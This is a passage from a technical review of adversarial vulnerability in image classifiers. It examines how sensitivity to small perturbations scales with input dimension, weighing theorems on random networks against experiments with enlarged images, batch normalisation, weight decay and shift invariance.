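| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | At most ‖x‖/√d, up to log factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also at least d(log d)² | Smooth or ReLU | At most ‖x‖/√d |
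| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed | Narrowest layer above a power of the log of the widest | ReLU | At most ‖x‖/√d |
| Montanari and Wu | Fixed | Grows with d at any rate | Almost any | At most ‖x‖/√d times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes |
| De Palma and colleagues | Fixed | Infinite | ReLU | At least ‖x‖/√d, up to log factors |
| Daniely, convolutional | Fixed for ReLU, any for odd activations | No upper limit; for ReLU, more than log d channels | ReLU or odd | At most ‖x‖/√c, where c is the number of input channels |
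| *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Fixed | Channel counts fall from layer to layer | Smooth | At most ‖x‖/√d |

### From random weights to the dimension argument

The gradient calculation assumed that the margin doesn't grow with d and that the network stays close enough to linear for the attack to work. The theorems prove both for random fully connected networks of fixed depth. With a per-pixel budget of 1/255 and a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a sign perturbation changes the label for half of random linear classifiers at about 62 × 62 colour pixels, and for 95% of them at about 181 × 181. Wide ReLU networks should behave similarly, since the ratio of their scores to their gradients is the same as for linear classifiers.

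The theorems also need no assumption about the data, so the vulnerability of these networks comes from the classifier. Daniely and Schacham stressed that their result holds for any distribution of inputs, including tasks for which some other classifier would be robust.

In these theorems, the margin stays small because the random weights are unrelated to the image. This is the poorly aligned case from the discussion of Tanay and Griffin's objection, and it holds here by construction. Training is meant to align the weights with features of the images. If training makes the margin grow like √d, the relative distance to a label change no longer shrinks, without contradicting the theorems. The labels a random network assigns are also arbitrary, so a change of label is not in itself an error.

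De Palma and colleagues identified one case where their lower bound still holds after training. If a random network of the same design generates the true labels, and Bayesian inference fits the classifier to them, the trained classifier has the same distribution as an untrained one once we average over the possible labels. Labels such as "cat" and "dog" presumably don't resemble the output of a random network, so we can infer little about photographs from this case. In their experiments, training barely changed the typical L1 distance to an adversarial example for MNIST digits but cut it to roughly a third for CIFAR-10 images. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to be vulnerable for the same reason as random ones.

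## Experiments with enlarged images

The theorems on random networks don't show whether the square-root law still holds after training. Enlarging images by copying pixels is the cleanest test, because it raises d without adding information. A researcher can train one network on the original images and others on enlarged copies, then compare how easy they are to attack.

### Gradient norms and vulnerability after training

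The law describes the L1 norm of the gradient, so it is relevant to adversarial attacks only if that norm still predicts vulnerability in trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images at their original size, using networks with six convolutional layers. They trained the networks by several methods, each at a range of strengths. Some methods penalised the L1 or L2 norm of the loss gradient, others used adversarial training with one-step attacks or seven-step PGD, and one penalised differences between the gradients of the class scores.

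For each network, they measured the average gradient norm and the vulnerability to PGD attacks limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The points fell almost on a single curve, whatever the training method. Two networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, even if only one had trained on attacked images. Other attacks, including one-step attacks and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary, changed the height of the curve but not its general shape.

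Gradient penalties and adversarial training also gave closely matching results, which the first-order approximation explains. In this version of adversarial training, the network minimises the average of the clean loss L and the loss under attack. With a per-pixel budget of ε, the loss under attack is roughly L + ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. The average is then

½(L + L + ε‖g‖₁) = L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁

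so training on sign perturbations is roughly the same as penalising the L1 norm of the gradient. The close match would be surprising if these networks were far from linear over such small steps.

The curve relates averages over many images, so it doesn't show how vulnerable a particular image is. The gradient also underestimates the damage from an attack. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 × 256, the gradient at a test image was on average only about half as large as the gradients between that image and its attacked version. But a constant factor of two would not affect how vulnerability scales with d.

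### CIFAR-10 at four sizes

For the main test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side. They trained a separate network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, including no PGD training. Every network had eight blocks of convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU, with 64 filters per block and max pooling after every second block. The number of parameters was the same at every image size.

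An ordinary filter covers a smaller share of a larger image. The experiments therefore used dilated filters, whose inputs are pixels spaced some distance apart. With a dilation of 8, for example, a filter uses every eighth pixel in each direction.

| Pixels per side | d | Dilation | Gradient L1 norm predicted by the square-root law, relative to 32 pixels | L2 norm of a sign perturbation of 0.08% |
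|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,072 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 12,288 | 2 | 2 | 0.09 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 4 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 8 | 8 | 0.35 |

The experiments used a PGD attack with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range. This is a fifth of one step of 1/255, so an ordinary 8-bit file could not store the attacked images. A tiny budget still makes sense here because attacks at 8/255 can already make ordinary CIFAR-10 networks misclassify every image, so a test at that budget might not show whether larger images increase vulnerability.

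After training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. The law therefore held in these networks even though training breaks the assumption that the weights are independent and uncorrelated. Clean accuracy was the same at all four sizes, so it would not have revealed the difference in vulnerability.

Some details fit the theory less well. In the theory for untrained networks, the L2 norm of the gradient does not depend on d, so the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm should grow like √d. In the trained networks, the L1 norm grew like √d but the ratio did not, so the L2 norm must have changed with image size. At 256 pixels, vulnerability also rose slightly less for a given increase in the gradient than it did at the smaller sizes.

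Adversarial training weakened the gradient norm's dependence on the input dimension d. As the training perturbations got larger, the norm grew more slowly with √d, until it no longer grew with image size. Accuracy hardly changed until this dependence had nearly disappeared, and began to drop at a training perturbation size of about 0.01% of the pixel range.

At any given clean accuracy, the PGD-trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likened the effect of PGD training to shrinking the images back to 32 × 32 before classifying them. But making the networks more robust than this quickly reduced their accuracy, even though many of the remaining adversarial perturbations were invisible. PGD training therefore removed the extra vulnerability that came with larger images, but not the vulnerability that the 32 × 32 networks already had.

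### Training images and test images

After about 50 epochs, the loss gradients on training images shrank steadily and stopped depending on d, even without adversarial training, while those on test images grew and scaled like √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggested that networks tend to return to their initial gradient properties away from the training images.

The network's confidence may partly explain the difference. The loss gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class, even if the score gradients do not. The score gradients could therefore grow like √d on training images without the loss gradient doing so. On test images, the network is sometimes confidently wrong, and the loss gradient does not shrink in those cases. Measuring the score gradients on both sets would help separate the two explanations.

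However, confidence does not fully explain the vulnerability. At 256 × 256 pixels, with little or no adversarial training, vulnerability and cross-entropy loss on test images both rose in the later epochs. Scaling up the scores alone could not have caused the rise in vulnerability, because it doesn't change the predicted labels. Stopping training when the test loss was lowest gave much less vulnerable networks, though training for longer could slightly improve clean accuracy.

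### Could a better classifier avoid the increase?

Shafahi and colleagues argue that a classifier of images enlarged by copying pixels can match the robustness of a classifier of the originals if it first averages each block of copies. This also holds for a per-pixel budget, because changing every value by at most ε changes each block average by at most ε. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary 256 × 256 networks therefore came from the networks or their training, not from the images.

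The design of those networks may have made averaging hard to learn. At each size, the dilation equals the width of a block of copies, so a first-layer filter takes only one pixel from each block it covers and can't average the copies. The pooling layers take maxima rather than averages. This design could account for some of the growth with d, and a network with wide undilated filters or average pooling might show less of it.

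Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable L2 robustness grows in proportion to image width when images are enlarged. They compared this theorem with experiments on MNIST digits enlarged from 28 to 56 and 112 pixels a side. Without adversarial training, the classifiers of larger digits were far easier to fool. Since the theorem rules out a fundamental link between vulnerability and input dimension d in this case, they attributed the result to weakness in the training process.

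These experiments measured perturbations in the L2 norm, so their result goes further than the square-root law. Under that law, the L2 norm of the gradient stays constant, so if the margin also stays constant, an attacker needs the same L2 distance at every image size. The next table compares this prediction with the others and with the measured curves, all relative to the 28-pixel classifier.

| | L2 distance at 56 pixels | L2 distance at 112 pixels | Change per pixel at 56 pixels | Change per pixel at 112 pixels |
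|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Square-root law, constant margin | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Constant weights, constant margin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Measured, ordinary training | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1/2 | Below 1/4 |
| Measured, adversarial training | About 2 | About 4 | About 1 | About 1 |

If the networks were roughly linear over the distance of the attack, the L2 norm of the gradient must have grown relative to the margin in the ordinary classifiers. The copied pixels may not have been the only cause. Shafahi and colleagues adapted only the fully connected layer to the larger images, so the convolutional filters covered a smaller share of each digit and the fully connected layer had many more inputs. These features of the network varied much less in the CIFAR-10 test.

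After adversarial training, the curve for 56 pixels was twice as wide as the one for 28, and the curve for 112 was twice as wide as the one for 56. Shafahi and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers were near the fundamental limit for MNIST, but the scaling alone doesn't establish that, because classifiers that tolerated only half the best achievable perturbation at every size would scale the same way. The scaling shows that adversarial training removed the disadvantage of the larger images, as it did on CIFAR-10. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the MNIST findings inconclusive because the setting is so simple.

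### The objection about batch normalisation

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* offers a different explanation of the CIFAR-10 result. It argues that batch normalisation, which every block in those networks used, was a confounding factor that made the analysis of untrained networks hold after training.

There is strong evidence that batch normalisation makes networks more vulnerable at a fixed image size. In an eight-layer VGG convolutional network, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under an L-infinity PGD attack from 52.9% to 35.7%. In a 16-layer VGG network on ImageNet, the share of attacked images with the correct class among the top five guesses fell from 32.8% to 22.0%. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020) also found this effect for batch normalisation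 and other normalisation methods.

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, traced the problem to the fixed averages that batch normalisation uses at test time. Adversarial images shift the values inside the network, so averages from training no longer fit them. The extra vulnerability disappeared when the researchers used statistics from the test batch instead. This mechanism doesn't depend on the number of pixels.

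But none of these results explains why vulnerability grew with d in the CIFAR-10 test, since the networks used batch normalisation at every size. Batch normalisation could explain the growth only if it made vulnerability rise faster with image size. The experiments on enlarged MNIST digits can test whether it does.

Besides the linear model, *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* tested a fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers. Some versions had batch normalisation on one hidden layer, and some had weight decay. The attack took 100 small gradient-sign steps with a per-pixel budget of 0.1, in units where the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows accuracy under attack.

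| Image width | Neither | Batch normalisation only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell as the images grew, whether or not the network used batch normalisation. The network was much more robust without batch normalisation. Clean accuracy stayed at about 98% throughout.

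This is clearer in the loss figures, because accuracy with batch normalisation is so low that it has little room to fall. The adversarial damage is the loss under attack minus the clean loss. From 28 to 84 pixels, it grew by a factor of 2.2 without batch normalisation and 2.3 with it, while the square-root law predicts a factor of 3. Batch normalisation multiplied the damage by 3.3 to 3.6 at each of the three sizes, so in this network it barely affected how vulnerability grew with d.

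The linear model's results support the same conclusion. It had no batch normalisation, yet without weight decay its damage at a budget of 0.1 grew by factors of 2.8, 4.9 and 7.1 at widths of 56, 84 and 112. The law predicts factors of 2, 3 and 4. The excess probably comes from the shape of the loss, which is nearly flat for images the model classifies correctly and confidently, and steepens as confidence falls. Doubling the shift in the score can therefore more than double the damage.

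Weight decay removed the trend. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was the same at 56 and 84 pixels without batch normalisation, and nearly the same with batch normalisation. This is a narrow test of the ReLU network, because it covers only two sizes and accuracy fell by less than six points between them even without weight decay. The hidden layers also grew with the images, from 392 units at 28 pixels to 3,528 at 84, although the paper reports the same trends with layers of constant width.

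### Why weight decay works on copied pixels

For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how weight decay offsets the copying. Suppose the weights on the b² copies of pixel i add up to Wᵢ. Only this sum affects the score of a clean enlarged image. For a given Wᵢ, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when each copy has weight Wᵢ/b². Weight decay therefore favours an equal division, which is also one of the best divisions against a per-pixel attack.

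With an equal division, the penalty for decay strength λ is

λ‖w‖₂² = (λ/b²) Σ Wᵢ²

The penalty on the original images would be λ Σ Wᵢ². If λ grows by a factor of b², in proportion to d, the two penalties are equal. The model then has the same optimum at every image size, with the same scores and the same L1 norm, so a per-pixel attack is equally effective at all sizes.

If λ stays constant instead, the penalty becomes weaker for larger images, and the optimal sums Wᵢ can grow. With no penalty, the clean loss is the same however each sum is divided among the copies, so whether the copies end up with equal weights depends on the initial weights and on how training changes them.

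The linear experiment roughly followed this rule, with decay strengths of 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.05 at the three larger sizes. The rule would give a strength of 0.0025 for the 28-pixel baseline, which had no weight decay.

The same reasoning applies to the first layer of a fully connected ReLU network, where every copy of a pixel also has its own weights. If the weights from a pixel's copies to a neuron have a fixed sum, weight decay again favours dividing that sum equally among the copies. The neuron then gives the same output as one that averages each block of copies first. This may explain why decay strengths tuned on the linear model also worked on the ReLU network without adjustment.

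### From MNIST to harder images

The mechanism doesn't carry over directly to the CIFAR-10 networks. Their filters had the same number of weights at every image size, so the copies of a pixel had no separate weights for weight decay to equalise. Batch normalisation also cancels changes in the scale of the convolutional weights. Weight decay might still help in some other way, but the MNIST results don't show that it would.

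CIFAR-10 is also a harder problem than MNIST when the input dimension is about the same. Shafahi and colleagues compared it with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56, which have 3,136 input values, while CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. Both data sets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. A penalty strong enough to cancel the effect of input dimension may reduce accuracy only a little on digits but much more on photographs.

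Even on MNIST, weight decay reduced the clean accuracy of the ReLU network at 84 pixels, from 98.3% to 97.0% without batch normalisation and from 98.3% to 93.3% with it. Even the smaller drop nearly doubled the error rate, from 1.7% to 3.0%.

The three sets of experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In all three, enlarging images by copying pixels made networks more vulnerable when there was no strong regularisation, and either adversarial training or weight decay could remove the increase. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* is less convincing on batch normalisation than on weight decay, since vulnerability also grew in its networks without batch normalisation. We don't yet know how much batch normalisation contributed to the slope that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found. The most useful next experiment would repeat the CIFAR-10 test with and without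 batch normalisation, and with weight decay at several strengths.

### Other ways of adding input values

Experiments with other methods of enlargement mostly show the same trend. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, resized MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks at each size and counted how many correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack.

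Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but it was also poor at very small sizes under every attack except Carlini–Wagner, an optimisation attack that seeks a small L2 perturbation. Sun and colleagues suggested that networks overfit when images are very small, which would also explain why clean accuracy fell there. Shrinking an image below its original size removes information, so results below that size do not show the effect of input dimension d alone.

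*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) added grey pixels around MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The paper presents the results as support for its claim that vulnerability grows with the gap between the input dimension and the intrinsic dimension. Padding tests a different weakness from copying. The grey border is the same in every image, so a classifier can give it zero weight without losing information. A linear classifier that did so would be no easier to attack than before. But if it gives the border any non-zero weights, an attacker can exploit those pixels too.

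*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) found that adversarially trained networks were most robust to L-infinity attacks at test resolutions somewhat above the training resolution. It found marginal gains against L2 attacks when the perturbation budget per pixel stayed constant.

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) kept the network and its input size the same, unlike the comparisons above, and changed which values the attacker could control. The attack targeted a score for detecting images from unfamiliar classes. The network, a Vision Transformer, needed images of 224 × 224 or 384 × 384 pixels, so the researchers enlarged 32 × 32 CIFAR images to fit. One version of the attack perturbed the enlarged image directly, and the other perturbed the small image before it was enlarged.

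The score was harder to manipulate by perturbing the small image than by perturbing the enlarged image directly. At 384 × 384, the direct attack controls 442,368 values, compared with 3,072 through the small image. With bilinear enlargement and a per-pixel budget, the direct attack can reproduce every perturbation available through the small image, so it can't be weaker if the attacker finds the best perturbation. Its advantage comes from fine patterns that enlarging a 32 × 32 image can't produce.

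## Input directions that the training data leave undetermined

When every training image consists of copied pixels, copies of the same pixel always have equal values during training. An attacker can still make them differ. A linear classifier's response to these differences depends on its random initial weights, because training never changes the part of the weights that determines this response.

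### The residue of the initial weights

For a linear score w·x, the loss on one training example depends on the weights only through w·x, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is a multiple of x. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a linear combination of training inputs to the weights. If a direction u is perpendicular to all the training inputs, w·u keeps its initial value throughout training.

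Copying a single-pixel image into a 2 × 2 block gives b = 2 and d = 4. Every input then has the form (x, x, x, x), and every update adds the same amount to all four weights. Suppose the weights start at 0.6, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.4, and the sum that fits the data best is 0.8. Training adds 0.1 to each weight and ends at 0.7, −0.3, 0.4 and 0. On clean images, this classifier gives the same scores as one with four weights of 0.2. But its L1 norm is 1.4 instead of 0.8, so a per-pixel attack shifts its score 75% further.

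Subtracting the average weight from each weight leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, −0.2) both before and after training. These differences sum to zero, so they don't affect the model's output on any clean image.

For an image of d₀ pixels, each copied b² times, the input dimension is d = b²d₀. If the initial weights are Gaussian with variance 1/d, subtracting each block's average leaves a variance of (1 − 1/b²)/d, which gives

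L1 norm of the residue ≈ 0.80 × √(d(1 − 1/b²))

For MNIST digits enlarged to 56, 84 and 112 pixels a side, this is about 39, 63 and 87. The L1 norm of the trained weights is, on average, at least this large. The best sum of weights for each block is the same at every image size, so the margin can stay constant while the shift an attacker can cause grows roughly in proportion to √d.

If the weights start at zero, all copies of a pixel receive the same updates and end with equal weights, which is the best way to divide the weight among them against a per-pixel attack. Weight decay also removes the residue. If it shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, the residue halves in about 700 steps and falls to 1% of its original size in about 4,600. This fits the experiments on enlarged digits, where weight decay removed the growth in vulnerability.

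Adversarial training with a per-pixel budget also acts on the residue, the part of the weights that clean images never affect, because it penalises the L1 norm of all the weights. According to *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), gradient descent on the loss under attack favours the direction with the largest margin under attack. With copied pixels, that direction has equal weights within each block.

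### Tilting the boundary at no cost

Tanay and Griffin described the same freedom geometrically. If images hardly vary along some direction, a flat decision boundary can tilt along it and come much closer to the images while changing few labels. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the images but shrinks the typical L2 distance to the boundary by a factor of about 6.

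If the variance is zero, the tilt has no effect on clean images. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) gave a short proof in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*. Let u be a unit vector with u·x = 0 for every image x, and replace the weights w with w + ku. Every clean score stays the same because (w + ku)·x = w·x, but the L2 distance from x to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w + ku‖₂, approaches zero as k grows.

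They also tilted a four-layer network trained on SVHN house-number photographs by editing its first-layer weights along 32 low-variance directions. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 norm of an adversarial perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Accuracy on clean images therefore gives little information about these directions.

The residue of random initialisation is one such tilt. Tanay and Griffin described a tilt with a different cause. In their SVM experiments, weak regularisation let the classifier tilt the boundary to fit individual training examples. Initialising the weights at zero would not prevent this, because training on the data moves the weights in those directions.

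### Two-layer networks with unused dimensions

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the residue argument to networks. They trained only the first layer and assumed that the data lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ of the d dimensions unused. If we rotate the inputs so that the unused dimensions become separate coordinates, those coordinates are zero in every training image, so training never changes the first-layer weights on them, regardless of the number of examples or steps.

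Let p be the share of hidden neurons that are active at an image. If the initial weights have the usual variance of 1/d, then with high probability the part of the score's gradient perpendicular to the data has an L2 norm between √(pℓ/2d) and √(2pℓ/d). When half the neurons are active and the data span only a small fraction of the d dimensions, this norm is between 0.5 and 1 for any d. If this part of the gradient is also spread evenly over the pixels, its L1 norm grows like √d, as it does before training.

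A second theorem shows that a perturbation perpendicular to the data can change the label. If ℓ is a fixed fraction of d and enough neurons with the opposing sign are active, the perturbation needs an L2 length of at most a constant times the network's score. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches about (log d)², while an image's L2 norm grows like √d. For images near that margin, the perturbation therefore shrinks relative to the image as d grows. The same direction works for every image, though its sign may have to be flipped.

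The second theorem covers only very narrow networks, because ℓ must be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), where m is the number of hidden neurons. This condition allows at most three neurons for MNIST and about 200 for ImageNet. Melamed and colleagues call it a technical limitation of the proof, and the theorem on gradients does not require it.

They also proved that smaller initial weights and weight decay help. If the initial variance is 1/(2d²) instead of 1/d, the perpendicular gradient has an L2 norm of at most 1/√d, with high probability. When the score is of constant size, an attacker using only perpendicular directions needs a perturbation about as long as the image. Weight decay of 0.1% per step achieves the same bound after about 3,700 steps for MNIST and 6,300 for ImageNet.

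*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* correctly objects that this vulnerability disappears if training continues until convergence. With logistic loss, the weights can keep growing along combinations of the training inputs while the residue stays the same size, so the residue's share of the weights approaches zero. But this may take far longer than anyone trains a network. In logistic regression on separable data, scores grow roughly like the logarithm of training time, so halving the residue's relative size requires roughly squaring the training time.

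### When neighbouring pixels differ slightly

Photographs usually vary at least slightly along every input direction. Neighbouring pixels are similar but not identical, so training slowly corrects the weights on their differences.

In a simple linear model, resolution affects how quickly gradient descent learns in low-variance directions. Suppose that all d pixel values have the same variance, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and gradient descent minimises the squared error. The variance along the average-brightness direction is then d + 1 times the variance along any direction that leaves average brightness unchanged. The step size must be small enough to keep the weights from overshooting in the brightness direction. If one step fully corrects the error in that direction, it corrects only 1/(d + 1) of the error in the others. About 37% of the error in those other directions remains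 after d steps, which is 784 steps at MNIST size and 150,528 at ImageNet size.

These numbers are only illustrative, because correlations in photographs fall with distance and practical training methods adjust their steps. But higher resolution seems to add few directions in which photographs vary much. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at three sizes. As d rose from 12,288 to 307,200, a nearest-neighbour estimate rose only from 20.9 to 22.8.

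Slow learning can also cause vulnerability when the neglected directions contain useful information. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, give the example of telling birds from insects. Wing length varies widely and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. The presence of a beak would distinguish the birds in these cases, but it varies much less than wing length in this example, so gradient descent is slow to learn to use it. As a result, the boundary can separate all the examples while still passing close to many of them.

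They proved that this happens in logistic regression and in two-layer linear networks. Learning in the low-variance directions slows as their variance falls relative to the others. In a small experiment with a neural network, training and test accuracy both reached 100% by epoch 100, but the boundary kept moving away from the data. Longer training and second-order methods, which adjust for differences in curvature, made networks more robust. Batch normalisation reduced the gain, which may be why longer training did not make the batch-normalised CIFAR-10 networks in the enlarged-image experiments more robust.

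*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* proposes another way that data can produce vulnerable weights. It models the data as clusters of images whose main signal occupies s dimensions. Each cluster also has its own small random offset in all d input values. The classifier learns to use these offsets because they help identify the cluster, and an attacker can then imitate them.

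If the variance of the offsets is proportional to s/d, the theorem's bound on the L2 norm of the required perturbation levels off as d grows. The bound on the L-infinity norm shrinks like √(log d/d), so the result agrees with the square-root law up to a logarithmic factor. The theorem holds for fully converged two-layer ReLU networks, regardless of the initial weights.

The offsets are tiny at each pixel, but in this model their total L2 norm is comparable to the main signal's. An attack on them therefore removes a real difference between clusters, even if a person might not see it. Copied pixels and a grey border that is the same in every image contain no such offsets, so the padding experiments in the same paper do not test the mechanism in its theorem.

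### Why training can prefer a fragile network

Gradient methods can produce a fragile network even when a robust one fits the data equally well. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network is trained with logistic loss and infinitesimally small steps. Once it has fitted all the examples, its weights provably approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the total squared weight while giving every example a margin of at least 1. In such a network, a large margin relative to the weights does not guarantee that the examples are far from the decision boundary in input space.

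Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate this with d training inputs. Input i has √d in position i and zero everywhere else. Half the inputs belong to the positive class and half to the negative. Two networks each have one hidden neuron per input position, with output weight +1 or −1 according to the class.

- In the robust network, neuron j computes ReLU(2xⱼ/√d − 1). It stays off until xⱼ exceeds √d/2, so small changes to the other input values have no effect.
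- In the fragile network, neuron j computes ReLU(xⱼ/√d). Any increase in xⱼ above zero turns it on.

Both networks give every training input a margin of exactly 1, but the fragile one has smaller weights and no constants. To fool it on a positive example, an attacker can add 4/√d to each of the d/2 input values that belong to the negative class. The negative neurons then add up to 2, and the score falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 2.8 for every d. Fooling the robust network requires a norm of at least √d/2, which is 50 when d = 10,000.

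The general theorem covers n training inputs of L2 norm √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A robust network exists for these inputs, and changing its classifications requires a perturbation proportional to √d. Training instead leads to networks whose classifications can be changed by a perturbation of order √(d/n), provided that neither class is too rare. If n is proportional to d, this size is constant. The theorem allows at most about d/3 examples, even if they are exactly perpendicular. In experiments with d between 100 and 1,000, however, Vardi and colleagues found that the same kind of perturbation worked with as many as d^1.5 examples.

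In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) extended the result to new test inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters whose centres have L2 norm √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other. A robust network can tolerate perturbations of up to √d/8, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) can fool the networks that training leads to. *Feature Averaging* (2024) traces similar behaviour to hidden neurons that learn weighted averages of the clusters' features, which lets a single perturbation exploit many clusters at once.

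These theorems explain fragility better than its growth with input dimension. An image has L2 norm √d in both settings, so the perturbation is about 1/√n or 1/√k of that norm, whatever d is. Copying pixels changes neither n nor k, so the bounds predict the same typical change per pixel at every image size. They would predict greater fragility at higher resolution if it revealed a larger number of distinct clusters. Haldar and colleagues also object that the perturbations in Frei and colleagues' theorem are comparable in size to the signal and therefore visible to people.

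### Shift invariance

The design of a network can shrink the margin even when the initial weights have no effect. A shift-invariant classifier gives an image the same label when its contents shift horizontally or vertically, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied an example with two greyscale images. One has a white dot of value 1 on a grey background of zeros, and the other has a black dot of value −1 in the same place.

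Without the shift constraint, a linear classifier can put all its weight on the dot's pixel, which places the images at an L2 distance of 1 from the boundary regardless of background size. A shift-invariant linear classifier must give the dot the same label in every position. The average of w·x over all shifts equals the average weight times the sum of the pixel values, so only that sum can separate the classes. The best choice is d equal weights of 1/√d, which gives scores of ±1/√d. This reduces the L2 distance to the boundary from 1 to 1/√d and the margin between the two classes from 2 to 2/√d.

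The attacker can reach the boundary from the white-dot image by lowering every pixel by 1/d. At 28 × 28 pixels, that is 0.0013, about a sixth of one step in an 8-bit file covering −1 to 1. Under a per-pixel budget, the shift-invariant classifier is therefore d times as easy to fool as the unconstrained one.

Singla and colleagues proved that infinitely wide two-layer networks behave the same way on these images. A fully connected network separates them by the dot, while a convolutional network with global average pooling separates them by the sum. The finite-width networks they trained gave similar results.

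The example concerns the size of the background more than resolution, because the dot stays one pixel wide as d grows. If we enlarge the whole image by copying pixels, the dot grows too, and the attacker has to change each pixel by the same amount at every size. The small margin comes from combining shift invariance with a linear boundary, and a nonlinear shift-invariant classifier can avoid it. For example, adding the largest and smallest pixel values gives a score of 1 for the white dot and −1 for the black one, and an attacker must then make a change of L2 length about 0.71 to reach the boundary, at any d.

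Singla and colleagues also varied the degree of shift invariance on MNIST while keeping the images the same size. They used one convolutional layer with 28 × 28 filters and changed the width of the wrapped border. With no border, the network was fully connected and gave an image the same label after a random shift about 18% of the time. With the widest border, this rose to 98%. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust.

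Tests on artificial data suggest that shift invariance reduces adversarial robustness when shifted copies occupy many new directions. With 2,000 input values and 50 random perpendicular vectors per class, the average L2 distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. With sine and cosine waves, whose shifted copies stay within the same few dimensions, the convolutional network was more robust, with an average distance of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network.

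In another test, fully connected networks became less robust as the number of random vectors per class rose from 50 to 200, with the distance falling from 0.106 to 0.060. When the researchers added a strong component shared by all the vectors in a class, the distances were 0.181 and 0.170. The margin between the classes therefore predicted robustness better than the number of dimensions the data occupied.

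### Weight decay, initial weights and real images

The table compares what each account predicts. Growth with d refers to a fixed per-pixel budget.

| Cause of vulnerability | Effect of weight decay | Effect of smaller initial weights | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue of the initial weights | Removes it | Removes it | Like √d, if the extra pixels have their own weights |
| Slow learning of useful low-variance directions | May slow or limit learning further | Little, since the weights must still grow | Yes, if higher resolution makes the variances more unequal |
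| Small offsets between clusters | Little | Little | Like √d, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Preference for small total weight | Little, since it favours the same solutions | None after full convergence | None if the number of clusters is fixed |
| Shift invariance with a linear boundary | None | None | Yes for a larger background, no for copied pixels |

Melamed and colleagues tested the residue account on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions within the original 784. In a three-layer network, smaller initial weights in the first layer made adversarial perturbations longer when the attacker could perturb the unused dimensions, but made almost no difference when the attacker had to stay within the 32 used ones. In the simulations of *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, smaller initial weights and weight decay helped only slightly. The two results are compatible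 because the MNIST data left the extra dimensions completely unused, whereas the simulated data had informative offsets in them. Neither result establishes which data set is more like photographs.

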